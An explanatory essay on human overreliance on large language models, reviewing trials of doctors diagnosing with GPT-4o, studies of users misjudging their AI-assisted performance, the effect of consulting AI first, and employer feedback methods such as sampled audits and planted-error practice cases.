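A trial in Pakistan tested whether a model helps doctors already trained to use one, so it is not evidence that the training works. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 doctors completed the trial, some with GPT-4o and some with only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 27.5 percentage points higher after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2) and took about the same time per case. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, says the study has since appeared in *Nature Health*.

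The researchers randomized only access to the model. Every doctor was to complete at least 10 hours of training first, according to the trial's registry entry, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025). LUMS puts the training at 20 hours. The 27.5 points are therefore the effect of giving GPT-4o to trained doctors. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have had to randomly assign doctors to training or no training, give both groups the model, and compare them. LUMS calls training in evaluating AI output essential, and it may be, but this trial did not test that.

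Comparisons between separate trials are inconclusive. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone closed when doctors used the model.

| Trial | Preparation | Gap, in points | Gain from using the model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | No AI course | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 10 to 20 hours | 39 | 27.5 | 71% |
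| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Brief demonstration | 12 | 9.9 | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Brief demonstration | 12 | 6.8 | 57% |

The trained doctors closed far more of the gap than Goh and colleagues' participants did. But Everett and colleagues' doctors closed about as much without a long course, using a system that required them to paste in the whole case. The trials also differed in their doctors, models and dates, so training is only one possible reason the trained doctors succeeded.

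GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI missed. Some of those cases may be due to chance, since a weaker performer sometimes beats a stronger one. If doctors had a real advantage in the rest, a doctor who could recognize such cases would do better than the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that even doctors with 20 hours of training still did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

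### Skill with AI and accurate self-assessment

People can become skilled at using a model without becoming good judges of its results. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. Their main analysis covers about 21,000 chats. Claude rated how skilfully the user worked with ChatGPT in each chat, and several models looked for failures. A failure was "visible" if the user reacted to it and "invisible" if the chat seemed to go well but the user didn't get what they needed.

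Chats by the most skilled users contained a failure 64% of the time, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Potts and Sudhof argue that skilled users attempt harder tasks and notice more of what goes wrong. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled.

Invisible failures were no less common in skilled users' chats, though. The published shares imply that about 26% of these chats had at least one, including chats that also had visible failures, compared with 21% for the least skilled users. Skilled users' tasks were harder, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale against 1.5. After adjusting for complexity and length, the researchers found that greater skill predicted success. But users who challenged answers counted as more skilled, and their challenges also made failures visible, so the method partly builds in a link between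 skill and visible failures.

The chats don't show what users believed about their results. Fernandes and colleagues asked people directly, after they had answered law-school admission questions with ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises their two studies, with 246 and 452 participants. In the first, ChatGPT's users scored about 3 points above a comparison norm but estimated their scores about 4 points too high. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

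People who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the studies did not teach anyone AI literacy, so they did not test whether it has this effect. People who are generally optimistic about their abilities may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores.

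People sometimes underestimate themselves after using AI. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of statistics students, those with unrestricted access to a model underestimated their final unaided performance by about 8 points, while those without a model overestimated theirs by about 8. The evidence is borderline because only one of two statistical tests showed a significant difference between the study's groups. The results are compatible with Fernandes and colleagues' findings, since a person can overestimate the work they do with a model and underestimate what they could do alone. Both mistakes would make them accept more of the model's answers.

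Feedback on people's own thinking may not correct such misjudgements. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, reports that this feedback made participants hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant but did not measurably improve their predictions of their own test scores.

### Consulting the AI before or after forming a view

The order of work might matter as much as training. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer first. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next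 steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, though that could be chance.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one sees, could affect both the doctor and the model. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, so the model had them in its input when it produced its supposedly independent analysis. The researchers examined 58 cases. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, but in 3% when the model had gone first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The model apparently followed the doctors' answers, so its agreement was little evidence that those answers were right.

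The 3% also suggests that doctors who saw the AI's list first rarely copied all of it. Everett and colleagues suspect that early advice is more persuasive, but these doctors recorded no opinion before seeing the list, so the trial can't show how much the AI changed their minds.

Seeing the AI first may therefore have helped because the advice was more independent, rather than because doctors think better in that order. A hospital could keep the advice independent by having the doctor record a view, running the model without that view, and then showing the doctor its answer. The trial did not test this arrangement. It also used a model that usually outperformed unaided doctors, so any order that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. With a less accurate model, it might be better for doctors to answer first.

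### Feedback an employer could supply

Jones and colleagues suspect that prompt, clear feedback is rarest where overreliance is most worrying. Employers could provide some of this feedback in four ways, but the case for these methods is mostly inferred from laboratory studies or research in other fields.

| Feedback | Tested with language models | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled audits | Immediate feedback on each answer changes reliance in laboratory experiments | Delayed reports on a sample would do the same |
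| Results by task type | Instruction on failures helped 20 people anticipate a model's errors | Professionals would then accept fewer wrong answers |
| Practice cases with planted errors | Planted errors can measure how often people accept wrong advice | Practice on them would improve people's judgement |
| Fresh tests after a model change | Different models fail on different types of task | Staff would adjust their reliance when told of the changes |

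When an expert audits a sample of past cases by working out the correct answers, the sample should include suggestions that staff rejected. An audit of accepted suggestions alone can't reveal underreliance.

The employer should then report the results for each type of task. Suppose an insurer audits 100 claim summaries and 100 payment calculations and finds errors in 4 summaries and 20 calculations. The overall error rate of 12% would hide this difference. If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error loses 60, the threshold for checking is about 8%, as before, so staff should check the calculations and could probably skip the summaries. But the true error rate for summaries could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the insurer should audit more of them before telling staff to stop checking.

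Staff need these results in a form they can use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a score of 85% on a standard test means little to most people, and suggests simple summaries of expected performance. A trial with physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, combined the model's baseline accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals for each case, so it can't show the effect of the accuracy figure alone.

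*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a case study of an assistant for human-resources questions, found that one-off guidance before launch was less effective because employees could forget it before they needed the tool. It also found that employees sometimes blamed the AI for problems caused by outdated or badly organised company information. An audit that records the cause of each error would show whether to fix the documents or warn people about the model.

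Practice cases with planted errors resemble a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. Choosing how many errors to plant is difficult. If one case in 20 contains an error, a trainee must work through 400 cases to see 20 errors. With a higher rate, trainees need fewer cases but may learn to distrust correct answers. Trainers could tell them that the rate is artificially high, and score them on the correct answers they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

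Finally, an employer can keep a set of its own past cases with known answers and test each new model on them before staff start using it. Stringham and colleagues' results suggest why this is necessary, since warnings about the five types of maths problem on which GPT-3.5 was weak would have been mostly out of date for GPT-4o. Here too, the employer needs to know the accuracy on each task as well as the average. If a new model raises average accuracy from 90% to 94% but lowers accuracy on one task from 98% to 85%, the people who most need to know are those who had rightly stopped checking that task.
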